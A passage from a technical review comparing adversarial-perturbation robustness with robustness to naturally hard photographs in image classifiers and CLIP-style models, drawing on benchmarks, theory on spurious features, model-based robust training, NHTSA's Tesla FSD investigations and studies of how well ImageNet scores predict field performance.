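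ConvNeXt-L's apparent effective robustness on ImageNet-A depends on the network used for comparison, so it can't be credited to adversarial training. ImageNet-A was filtered with ResNet-50, so ResNets do badly on it, and comparison with them makes any network of another design look robust. Adversarially trained Swin-S, a smaller relative of Swin-B, scores 10.6% on ImageNet-A, while a normally trained ViT-B with the same standard accuracy of 75.8% scores 11.4%.

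Liu and colleagues describe ViT, a plain transformer, as an exception to the general drop in robustness to natural changes. They suggest that the perturbed images act as extra training data for a design with few built-in assumptions about pictures. But they base the exception on an average over ten test sets. ViT-B's average rises from 35.8% to 39.1%, mainly because it gains about 18 points on ImageNet-R, 12 on sketches and 11 on stylised images. It loses accuracy on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so it is not an exception on photographs of objects in unusual settings or from unusual angles.

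### Larger models and recent work

In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered ImageNet-A accuracy more for larger ConvNeXt networks. The small version lost 20.8 points, the medium 24.4 and the large 27.2. The adversarially trained versions improved with size, from 10.5% to 14.1%, but the normally trained ones improved more. The best adversarially trained network on ImageNet-A was Swin-L, at 18.1%. A normally trained Swin-L that was pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection scored 61.0%, though some of that difference comes from the extra data.

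Extra data did not combine well with adversarial training either. Pre-training on the full collection raised the normal ConvNeXt-L from 41.3% to 59.8% on ImageNet-A. When Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-B from a network pre-trained this way, its standard accuracy rose by only 0.9 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1. Starting ViT-B from CLIP's image encoder lowered both accuracies, with standard accuracy falling from 74.7% to 69.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had to rebuild the network and lost much of what CLIP had learned.

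More recent projects avoid this by training on perturbed images from the start and on a far larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP this way, and also used perturbed images later to train a version of LLaVA to answer questions about pictures. On ordinary ImageNet images, ΔCLIP is nearly as accurate as the original CLIP, and AdvXL's largest network is about as accurate as the normal ConvNeXt-L.

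Scale has therefore removed much of the drop in ordinary accuracy, which was the main reason for the losses on real photographs. If the loss predicted from ordinary accuracy is close to zero, even slight effective robustness produces a net gain. That makes large adversarially trained models more promising than the networks in ARES-Bench, but accuracy on ordinary and attacked ImageNet images cannot show whether they have any effective robustness on hard photographs. The fullest set of matched comparisons on ImageNet-A is still the one from 2023, in which scale did not change the result.

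Perception Encoder and DINOv3 reached their high scores on ImageNet-A through more data, larger networks and better training objectives, without adversarial training.

Adversarial training still greatly reduces the accuracy of smaller networks on ordinary images. *Generalist++* (2025) proposes combining learners that train separately on ordinary and perturbed images. On ImageNet, this method raised the standard accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. Its standard accuracy is still about ten points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the predicted loss on new photographs remains large.

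Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests included noise, masks, altered objects, image corruptions and the renditions of ImageNet-R, none of which requires access to the model. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of these attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected data, such as DINOv2, did better than others trained on much larger but less selective datasets. ResNet-50s with adversarial fine-tuning were more robust to changes in structure but not in colour. This fits the uneven results on natural images, where adversarial training helps with drawings and sculptures but not with most other distribution shifts.

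Many developers now start from a pre-trained network and add robustness while adapting it to their own task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests this approach with 40 pre-trained networks, two forms of adversarial training and six datasets, and reports 7,200 measurements. Networks already trained adversarially did best when little computation was available for adaptation, but their advantage shrank in larger networks. With enough computation, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets often did better.

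All 23 kinds of perturbation in that benchmark are synthetic, and the paper acknowledges a gap between them and real-world changes. It cites Taori and colleagues for the weak correlation between robustness to synthetic changes and robustness to real-world ones. It also cites a 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues for the claim that the correlation is much stronger when a test covers a broad range of synthetic changes. That claim is a good argument for testing with many kinds of perturbation, but it gives little support to training with only one. Taori and colleagues averaged over 38 types of corruption and still found a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

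The two kinds of robustness can also diverge within a single training run, even without adversarial training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT-B on new datasets and tested it repeatedly during training. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 1/255 rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%.

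The test of natural shifts used DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles, including photographs and sketches. Models trained on one style were tested on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles closely followed accuracy on the familiar one and, unlike accuracy under attack, did not decline later in training. A developer who stopped training when robustness to PGD peaked would therefore lose accuracy on both ordinary images and unfamiliar styles.

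## Why robustness to one does not bring robustness to the other

Adversarial training makes a network resist small pixel changes but usually leaves it no better on hard photographs. Conversely, models trained on hundreds of millions of web images classify many ImageNet-A photographs correctly, but a white-box attacker can reduce their accuracy to zero.

### Pretrained models on both tests

In the paper that introduced ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP on ordinary and hard photographs, then attacked photographs from the same test sets with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Two of the methods, TeCoA and FARE, fine-tune OpenAI's CLIP on perturbed ImageNet images. TeCoA trains the model to match each perturbed image with its class name, while FARE trains it to keep the features that the original CLIP extracts from the unperturbed image. Each table cell gives accuracy without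 the attack, followed by accuracy under attack.

| Model (training budget) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (none) | 76.6% → 0% | 77.5% → 0% | 71.7% → 0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.5% → 17.4% | 40.6% → 1.2% | 53.4% → 4.7% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.1% → 35.7% | 32.5% → 2.1% | 47.6% → 9.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.8% → 35.4% | 23.7% → 2.6% | 43.9% → 9.7% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 74.9% → 42.5% | 19.8% → 3.0% | 39.6% → 13.1% |
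| ΔCLIP | 74.8% → 60.0% | 46.1% → 21.6% | 63.3% → 42.9% |

OpenAI's CLIP has the best scores on both sets of hard photographs and the worst scores under attack. Among the four fine-tuned models, those with higher accuracy on attacked ImageNet images mostly have lower accuracy on ImageNet-A.

TeCoA at 2/255 was fine-tuned from a version of CLIP for smaller images, which scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 70.8% on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 38.3 on ImageNet-A, so a fall in ordinary accuracy cannot explain the loss on ImageNet-A. The perturbations may not be the only cause, though. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Robustness* that even standard fine-tuning of such models often damages one kind of robustness.

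ΔCLIP also scored far lower on ImageNet-A (46.1%) than the original CLIP, but the difference in their training images could explain the whole gap. An OpenCLIP model trained without perturbations on a third dataset scored 46.5%, with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy.

Photographs that are naturally hard to recognize can also be easier to attack. Under attack, ΔCLIP retains 80% of its normal accuracy on ImageNet but only 47% on ImageNet-A. A likely reason is that the model has lower confidence in its correct answers on hard photographs, so a smaller perturbation can change them.

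In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP with networks of the same design trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using BIM, a white-box attack that repeats small FGSM steps, and NES, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from many queries.

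| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Under BIM | Under NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 76.13% | 0.81% | 35.77% | 0.1% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.85% | 22.75% | 39.82% | 0% | 30.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 84.20% | 50.64% | 51.12% | 0.7% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.94% | 49.39% | 53.45% | 0% | 42.8% |

CLIP training raises ObjectNet accuracy for both designs, even though it lowers ImageNet accuracy by more than 16 points. It gives no protection against BIM. For all six CLIP networks in the benchmark, the median smallest change that let BIM succeed was about 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, or a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit file. CLIP also did worse under NES, by more than its lower starting accuracy explains. According to the paper, overlap between CLIP's training images and the natural test sets may account for part of its success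 on them.

Newer work shows the same pattern. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA versions of CLIP. These six averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached, both below ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2, a more recent image-and-text model from Google, did best on nearly all the natural tests. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), the open assistant LLaVA "almost completely fails" at a perturbation budget of 8/255 when it uses the original CLIP to process images. Transferred perturbations still fool closed models from 2026.

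Llama 3.2 Vision is a partial exception. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that the model's accuracy on questions about pictures fell sharply at small perturbation budgets, then levelled off about 10 points below normal. The plateau may reflect a sturdier design or a weak attack. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the picture altogether, so a strong attack should do more damage as the budget grows.

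These comparisons favour the pretrained models in one respect, because the attacker computed each perturbation against the model under test, whereas the ImageNet-A photographs were chosen earlier for having fooled ResNet-50. CLIP's 77.5% score therefore does not show how it would perform if someone searched for photographs that fool CLIP. For the same reason, the score does not refute Carlini and colleagues' view that a model vulnerable to small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

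### Distance from the original image

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) explains the gap between the two kinds of robustness geometrically. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The perturbed images within an attack's budget fill a small region around that point, called a norm ball. Photographs of the same street sign in increasingly heavy snow trace a path that soon leaves the ball and continues far beyond it.

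A rough calculation shows how far. Suppose that someone photographs a dog twice in the same pose, in front of two backgrounds. The background fills half of a 224 × 224 picture, which is 75,264 values, and each of these differs by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between the photographs is

√75,264 × 0.25 ≈ 68.6

An L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 6.1, and the second photograph is more than eleven times that distance away. Each background value changes by about 16 times the budget. A new pose or a branch in front of the dog has a similar effect because it moves edges or covers part of the animal.

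Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct label everywhere inside the ball, but it does not constrain the label for an image 68.6 away. Training on web photographs covers many poses and backgrounds, but a camera is unlikely to record the particular combination of 150,528 tiny changes computed from the gradient. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that the decision boundary is far from a typical image in most randomly chosen directions, but that virtually every image has some direction in which the boundary is very close.

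The sets also differ in shape. The ball extends in every direction, while the snowy images vary along only a few, such as the amount of snow and its density. A network can therefore classify every image in the ball correctly and still fail on snowier images outside it, or classify all the snowy images correctly and still fail when one of them is changed slightly in another direction.

This argument shows that neither kind of robustness guarantees the other, but training on perturbations inside the norm ball may still help with images outside it. The gains on paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R suggest that the network sometimes learns something useful for such images.

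Chopra and colleagues found a similar separation in CLIP's features. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet in several ways and averaged its features for each class. They then measured how similar these averages were to the averages for images from shifted test sets and for images under a PGD attack at 4/255. A similarity of 1 means that two averages point in the same direction.

| Fine-tuning method | Match under natural and synthetic shifts | Match under attack |
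|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| WiSE-FT, which stays close to the original weights | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| TeCoA | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GRACE | 0.89 | 0.85 |

WiSE-FT preserved the features best under shifts, but its accuracy under attack was 0%. TeCoA kept its features steadier under attack but lost more of them under shifts.

GRACE, Chopra and colleagues' method, trains for both kinds of robustness at once. It restricts how far the weights can move, trains the network to tolerate small changes in them, and penalises differences between the features of an image and those of its perturbed copy. The fine-tuned model averaged 57.0% accuracy on the shifted test sets, compared with 57.4% for CLIP before fine-tuning, and reached 22.4% under attack. That is low compared with the 60.0% reached by ΔCLIP, a much larger model, but it shows that a network can become more robust to attacks without losing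 much accuracy on shifted test sets.

### Why training against attacks can favour the background

Distance explains why adversarial training may fail to help on hard photographs, and *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offers a reason why it can do harm. The paper divides image features into core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which go with the label in the training data but do not determine it. For example, a cow's shape is a core feature and the grass behind it is a spurious one, so a network that relies on the grass can misclassify a cow on a beach.

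Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number Y from a list of features X with weights θ. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the features, and the loss is the squared error under the worst perturbation:

L(θ) = E[ max_(‖δ‖_p ≤ ε) (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

The attacker can push the prediction in the wrong direction by exactly ε‖θ‖_q. For an L2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the ordinary length of the list of weights. For an L-infinity attack, it is the sum of their absolute values. If the features and the noise are Gaussian, the prediction error without an attack is also Gaussian, with some standard deviation σ, and its average size is √(2/π) σ, or about 0.80σ. Squaring the sum of that error and the attacker's push gives

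L(θ) = σ² + 2√(2/π) · σ · ε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The first term is the ordinary error and the last is the damage that the attack would do to a perfect predictor.

In a simple example, two features each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Only the first feature causes the label Y, which equals that feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker's budget is 0.5.

A model that uses only the core feature has weights (1, 0). Its ordinary error is the noise variance, 0.01, and its weights have length 1, so the L2 loss is

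0.01 + 0.080 + 0.25 = 0.340

A model that divides its weight equally has weights (0.5, 0.5). Its ordinary error is higher, because the second feature is an imperfect substitute for the first:

σ² = 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.06

But its weights have a length of only 0.707, so the attacker can push the prediction by 0.354 instead of 0.5. The L2 loss is

0.06 + 0.138 + 0.125 = 0.323

The table adds a third model, which puts three-quarters of its weight on the core feature. The two features are no longer correlated in the last row.

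| | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.06 |
| Loss under L2 attack | 0.340 | 0.273 | 0.323 |
| Loss under L-infinity attack | 0.340 | 0.392 | 0.505 |
| Ordinary error after the correlation breaks | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.51 |

Under an L2 attack, both models that use the spurious feature do better than the core-only model, which ignores it. If a model relies on one feature, an attacker can apply the whole perturbation budget to it, whereas a second feature forces the attacker to divide the budget. But when the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label, the model that weights both features equally has 51 times the error of the core-only model.

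The order reverses under an L-infinity attack because the attack's budget applies to each feature separately. The attacker can move both features by 0.5 at once, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection and adds ordinary error.

Moayeri and colleagues found an exception when spurious features vary on a larger scale than core ones. If the spurious feature is three times as large, the model can use it in the same way with only a third of the weight. The equal split becomes (0.5, 0.167), so the weights sum to 0.667 and the L-infinity loss falls to 0.301, below the core-only model's 0.340. In a photograph, an example would be a background of open water where other classes have forest, which a small pixel change cannot imitate.

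The researchers acknowledge limits to their theory. It treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, though in a real picture they can overlap, as an object's shape and colour do. It also describes the loss that adversarial training aims to minimise rather than what a network learns from a limited set of images.

### Tests on twenty ResNets

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by comparing twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary versions of the same two designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The twenty included one network of each design for each of five L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

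All the networks kept roughly the same share of their ImageNet accuracy on photographs with added noise, blur or digital distortion, which affect an object and its background alike. On ObjectNet, where objects appear in unusual places and positions, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share than the others. The researchers conclude that adversarial training does extra harm when a test breaks the usual link between object and setting.

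The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share also rises with accuracy among ordinary networks. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, it was 24% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 32% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-L. It is fairer to compare networks of equal ImageNet accuracy. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scored 2.3 points lower on ObjectNet than an ordinary ResNet-152 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and the two networks have different architectures. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so it cannot isolate the effect of background.

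ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and includes two versions in which the objects are cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random picture. The difference in accuracy between the two, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on the background matching the object.

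Nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary network of the same design, but only five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones did. The ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This was an extreme case, since training at that budget also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 75.80% to 56.13%.

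Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, gave similar results. In its training set, 95% of the land birds and water birds appear on a matching background, compared with half in the test set. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the L-infinity-trained ones had a larger gap between matched and mismatched pictures than the ordinary network did.

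A further test added noise to the object and the background separately and compared how much accuracy fell. L2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object, both in a task with ten broad classes and on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but L-infinity training did so only in the ten-class task. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a small pixel change is enough to make one class's background resemble another's, so backgrounds offer less protection against an attack.

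The L2 results match the theory well, and the L-infinity results are mixed, as the theory predicts. Most of the ImageNet attacks and defences that researchers compare use L-infinity budgets, so reliance on backgrounds explains at best part of why those networks do poorly on hard photographs. Some L-infinity-trained networks depended less on the background than ordinary ones. Moayeri and colleagues' theory explains how such training could leave a spurious feature unused, but they say it does not explain why reliance on the background would fall.

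### When L-infinity perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which a reduction should occur. They study a binary classifier on data with a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. They also vary how easily each feature separates the two classes.

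Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change as the network learns. The researchers therefore use a simpler procedure. They train one classifier on clean data, compute perturbations against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

With moderately biased training data, L-infinity perturbations made the second classifier more accurate on this balanced test than the first. When ζ was close to 1, this gain remained only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier, perturbations in either norm lowered accuracy. L2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

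A simplified calculation suggests why the amount of bias matters. Suppose both features have an average size of 1 and can be positive or negative. The core feature's sign always matches the label, so its average pull towards the label is 1. If the spurious feature's sign matches the label 60% of the time, its average pull is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 moves both features by 0.1 away from the label. The core feature's pull falls by a tenth, to 0.9, while the spurious feature's pull falls by half, to 0.1, so the second classifier gains less from using the spurious feature. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, its pull falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which is almost the same proportion as the core feature loses.

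An L2 perturbation instead moves each feature in proportion to the weight that the first classifier gives it, so a spurious feature with a small weight hardly moves, and most of the perturbation falls on the core feature.

This analysis could explain why the L-infinity-trained ResNets relied less on backgrounds, but nobody has shown that it does. The experiments use linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, and the researchers say it remains difficult to measure how separable a feature is in real images. A developer therefore cannot yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training on a given set of photographs will help or harm.

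### The case for a common cause

Other researchers see the two problems as more closely related. Ford and colleagues (2019) link errors on small perturbations to errors in random noise. If a network misclassifies some noisy copies of an image, it can be expected to misclassify some images close to the original too. On this view, small perturbations and grainy photographs expose the same imperfection.

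The connection is exact if the decision boundary is flat. Suppose that it lies at an L2 distance d from an image, and that someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. The noise crosses the boundary with probability

p = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then d is about 0.23. The noise itself has a typical L2 length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8, on a 224 × 224 image. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change 167 times smaller than noise that fools the network once in a hundred tries.

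This explains how a network can seem robust to noise and still be easy to attack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks withstand random noise until its variance is very large. For a flat decision boundary to be at an L2 distance of 2, the network's error rate at this noise level would have to be below one in 10^88, which is too low for any noise test to confirm.

Real boundaries are curved, so the formula does not give the exact distance. A weaker result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. With the same figures, it implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

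The noise argument convincingly explains why small adversarial perturbations exist, and it suggests that a defence against them should also reduce errors on noisy images. It does not extend to most of the photographs in ImageNet-A, because a new background or pose is a large, structured change in a particular direction, whereas noise spreads evenly in all directions around an image. In a 2020 experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, even training on noise helped little on ImageNet-A.

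Relying on spurious features can make a network more accurate under attack, so removing them may not help against both kinds of failure. This contradicts another version of the common-cause view, that networks are open to attack because they rely on spurious features, which an attacker can manipulate. Moayeri and colleagues built a counterexample from CIFAR-10 by making most images in five of the classes slightly redder and most images in the other five slightly greener, then training ordinary networks on them. When the test images had the same tints, networks trained with a stronger link between colour and class were more accurate under attack, by a margin up to four times as large as on unattacked images.

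The tint, at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, probably helped because it was too large for a small attack to undo. The researchers call the example contrived, and other spurious features, such as faint textures, may still make networks easier to attack. But the example does show that being spurious and being easy to perturb are separate properties, so a background can be a poor guide to the label and still be hard for a norm-bounded attacker to change.

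### Training against natural variation

If the norm ball is the wrong set of images for natural failures, a developer can keep the procedure of adversarial training and replace the set. Robey and colleagues call this model-based robust training. The model in the name is a function G(x, δ) that takes an image x and returns the same scene under other conditions. The setting δ controls the conditions, for instance how much snow is falling. The training goal becomes

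min_θ Σ_(x,y) max_(δ ∈ Δ) L(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y)

where Δ is the set of allowed settings. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, this is ordinary adversarial training.

For rotation or a change of background colour, a programmer can write G directly. Nobody has a formula that adds snow to a photograph, so in that case the researchers train a generative network on unlabelled pictures from two conditions, such as clear weather and light snow. Training the classifier then takes three steps:

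1. Take a batch of labelled images and generate versions of them under different settings of δ.
2. Choose which versions to use. One algorithm (MRT) tries several random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss, another (MAT) follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and a third (MDA) keeps all the random versions.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on both the generated and the original images, with the original labels.

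The search in the second step is much smaller than a pixel attack, because δ has far fewer dimensions than the image.

One experiment used CURE-TSR, a set of street-sign pictures with conditions graded from level 0 (clear) to level 5 (such as a blizzard). The generator learned from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2. The comparison networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with PGD, had the advantage of labelled pictures from both levels. The table shows accuracy at level 5, which none of the networks had seen.

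| Condition | Standard training | PGD training | Model-based training (MRT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

Model-based training did best in all four conditions, and PGD training did worse than standard training in two of them. Model-based training's advantage was smaller in milder conditions. In snow at level 4, for example, MRT scored 77.8% and PGD training scored 77.3%.

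The researchers also tried MDA on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions. The generator learned each corruption from ten classes, and the classifier was trained and tested on fifty others. Compared with standard training, MDA raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% on changed brightness, from 16.3% to 36.0% on frost and from 8.7% to 24.6% on fog.

The comparison with AugMix, an existing method that mixes ready-made image distortions into training, is less reliable. AugMix scored 29.1% on fog, better than MDA, but only 1.10% on snow and 0.56% on brightness. Random guessing among fifty classes would score 2%, so something probably went wrong in those AugMix runs.

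These results support the distance argument, since training helped most when it covered the kind of change in the test. They also show that a developer has to know which variation to expect and have pictures of it, and that the classifier gains robustness only to variation the generator can produce. Robey and colleagues combined two kinds of variation and reused generators on new datasets, but their twelve datasets do not include ImageNet-A. Its photographs differ from ordinary ones in pose, background, size and lighting, in combinations that nobody listed beforehand.

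*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) extends this approach to training on several known sources of images and testing on an unfamiliar one, with applications in medical imaging. The dissertation also considers certificates against real-world shifts. Like a certificate for a norm ball, such a certificate would guarantee robustness, but only to the variation that the generator describes.

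## Which threat model better anticipates deployment failures

A developer who wants to know how a classifier will fail in use can attack it with small pixel changes or try it on hard photographs. Either test could anticipate failures in three ways:

- Ranking: a model that beats another on the test also makes fewer errors in use.
- Naming: the test identifies the kind of image that will fail, such as road signs in low sun.
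- Frequency: the test gives a good estimate of the share of images that the model will get wrong in use.

A test can be good at ranking models, predicting their error rates in use, or identifying the images they will misclassify, and still be bad at the other two. For example, if two models have error rates of 10% and 20% on a test but 1% and 2% in use, the test ranks them correctly but overstates both error rates tenfold. These error rates also don't show which images the models will misclassify.

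### Crashes without an attacker

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect as failing to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

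The agency closed that stage in March 2026, having counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and began a deeper one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the defect more narrowly. FSD's monitoring function should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning until immediately before impact, or none at all. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

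Missing the vehicle ahead is a perception error. The late warning is a separate failure in the monitoring function that left drivers little time to step in. NHTSA does not attribute any of these crashes to planning, the part of the system that decides what the car should do.

The cameras may be part of the cause. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". A better classifier cannot recover a car that glare has washed out of the image. Tesla began work on an update to the monitoring function the day after it reported the fatal crash, and estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

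A second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, is harder to classify. It covers 2.88 million Teslas and 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a reprint of Xinhua's report *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD misidentified traffic lights, and others complained that it did not stop fully. A car that runs a red light may have made a perception error by misreading the light, or a planning error by driving on after reading it correctly, and an image test could anticipate only the perception error.

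Neither threat model specifically includes glare, fog or dust. A norm-bounded perturbation leaves the picture clear. ImageNet-A's reviewers would have rejected most pictures from a blinded camera as unclear, and a picture does not qualify as a natural adversarial example if people cannot make out the car ahead. Tests that vary the severity of the weather, such as those Robey and colleagues ran on street-sign pictures, come much closer to what happened on the road.

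The crash count also isn't a failure rate. Nine crashes among the 2,410,002 vehicles in the first investigation is one for every 268,000 vehicles, but some owners may hardly use FSD. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply the denominator for a rate. The current stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

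### Whether test scores rank models correctly in the field

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 network designs on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical tasks. The table covers the designs that scored above 70% on ImageNet. A slope of 0.11 means that a 10-point gain on ImageNet is associated with a 1.1-point gain on the field images.

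| Field images | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Retinas, graded for diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in cells, under a microscope | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin lesions, checked for melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaves, checked for disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use, seen by satellite | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A flat slope can mean that a task has become too easy. Nearly every design scored above 98.5% on the satellite images, so better ones had little room to improve. There was more room on the retina images, where the winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians (1 is perfect). Fang and colleagues entered a ResNet-50 trained with larger images, more augmentation and more data, which scored 0.896. The larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890 with similar changes, which suggests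 that training mattered more than the choice of network.

Earlier research had found that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicts accuracy on twelve other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that the images in all twelve came from the web. They suggest that a large enough model trained on enough web images will do well on almost any test drawn from the web, without necessarily improving on images from a clinic or a camera trap. ImageNet-A has the same problem, since its photographs also came from the web.

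A design's scores on other field datasets predict its score on a given field dataset better than its ImageNet accuracy does. For five of the six tasks, the average of those other scores explained differences between designs that ImageNet accuracy did not.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 pretrained models on nine ecology tasks, training only a simple classifier on top of each model. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average ecology score was 0.55. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, it was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65). For example, DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but on camera-trap images DINOv2 scores 30.5 and AIMv2 scores 20.5 on a metric that weights every species equally.

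Stevens concludes that ImageNet puts about 30% of pairs of these stronger models in the wrong order. This estimate is probably too low, because its formula, (1 − ρ)/2, is exact for a different correlation measure, Kendall's tau. If the scores were jointly normal, a rank correlation of ρ = 0.42 would mean about 36% of pairs were in the wrong order.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet is better evidence of how models rank than of their error rates, because models that do well on it also tend to do well on other benchmarks. That seems right for web photographs, but the field results are a reason for caution with other kinds of images. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) also finds that the problem of ranking vision methods on new kinds of images is far from solved.

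These studies used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the predictor, so they provide only indirect evidence about the two threat models. ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy once a model is better than the filter model, so the two probably rank strong models similarly. Robust accuracy may be a worse predictor of deployment performance. A fine-tuned CLIP reached 83.4% on Fang and colleagues' camera-trap images, more than any of the 19 designs. But the original CLIP scores zero under a white-box attack, so ranking models by robust accuracy would have put it last.

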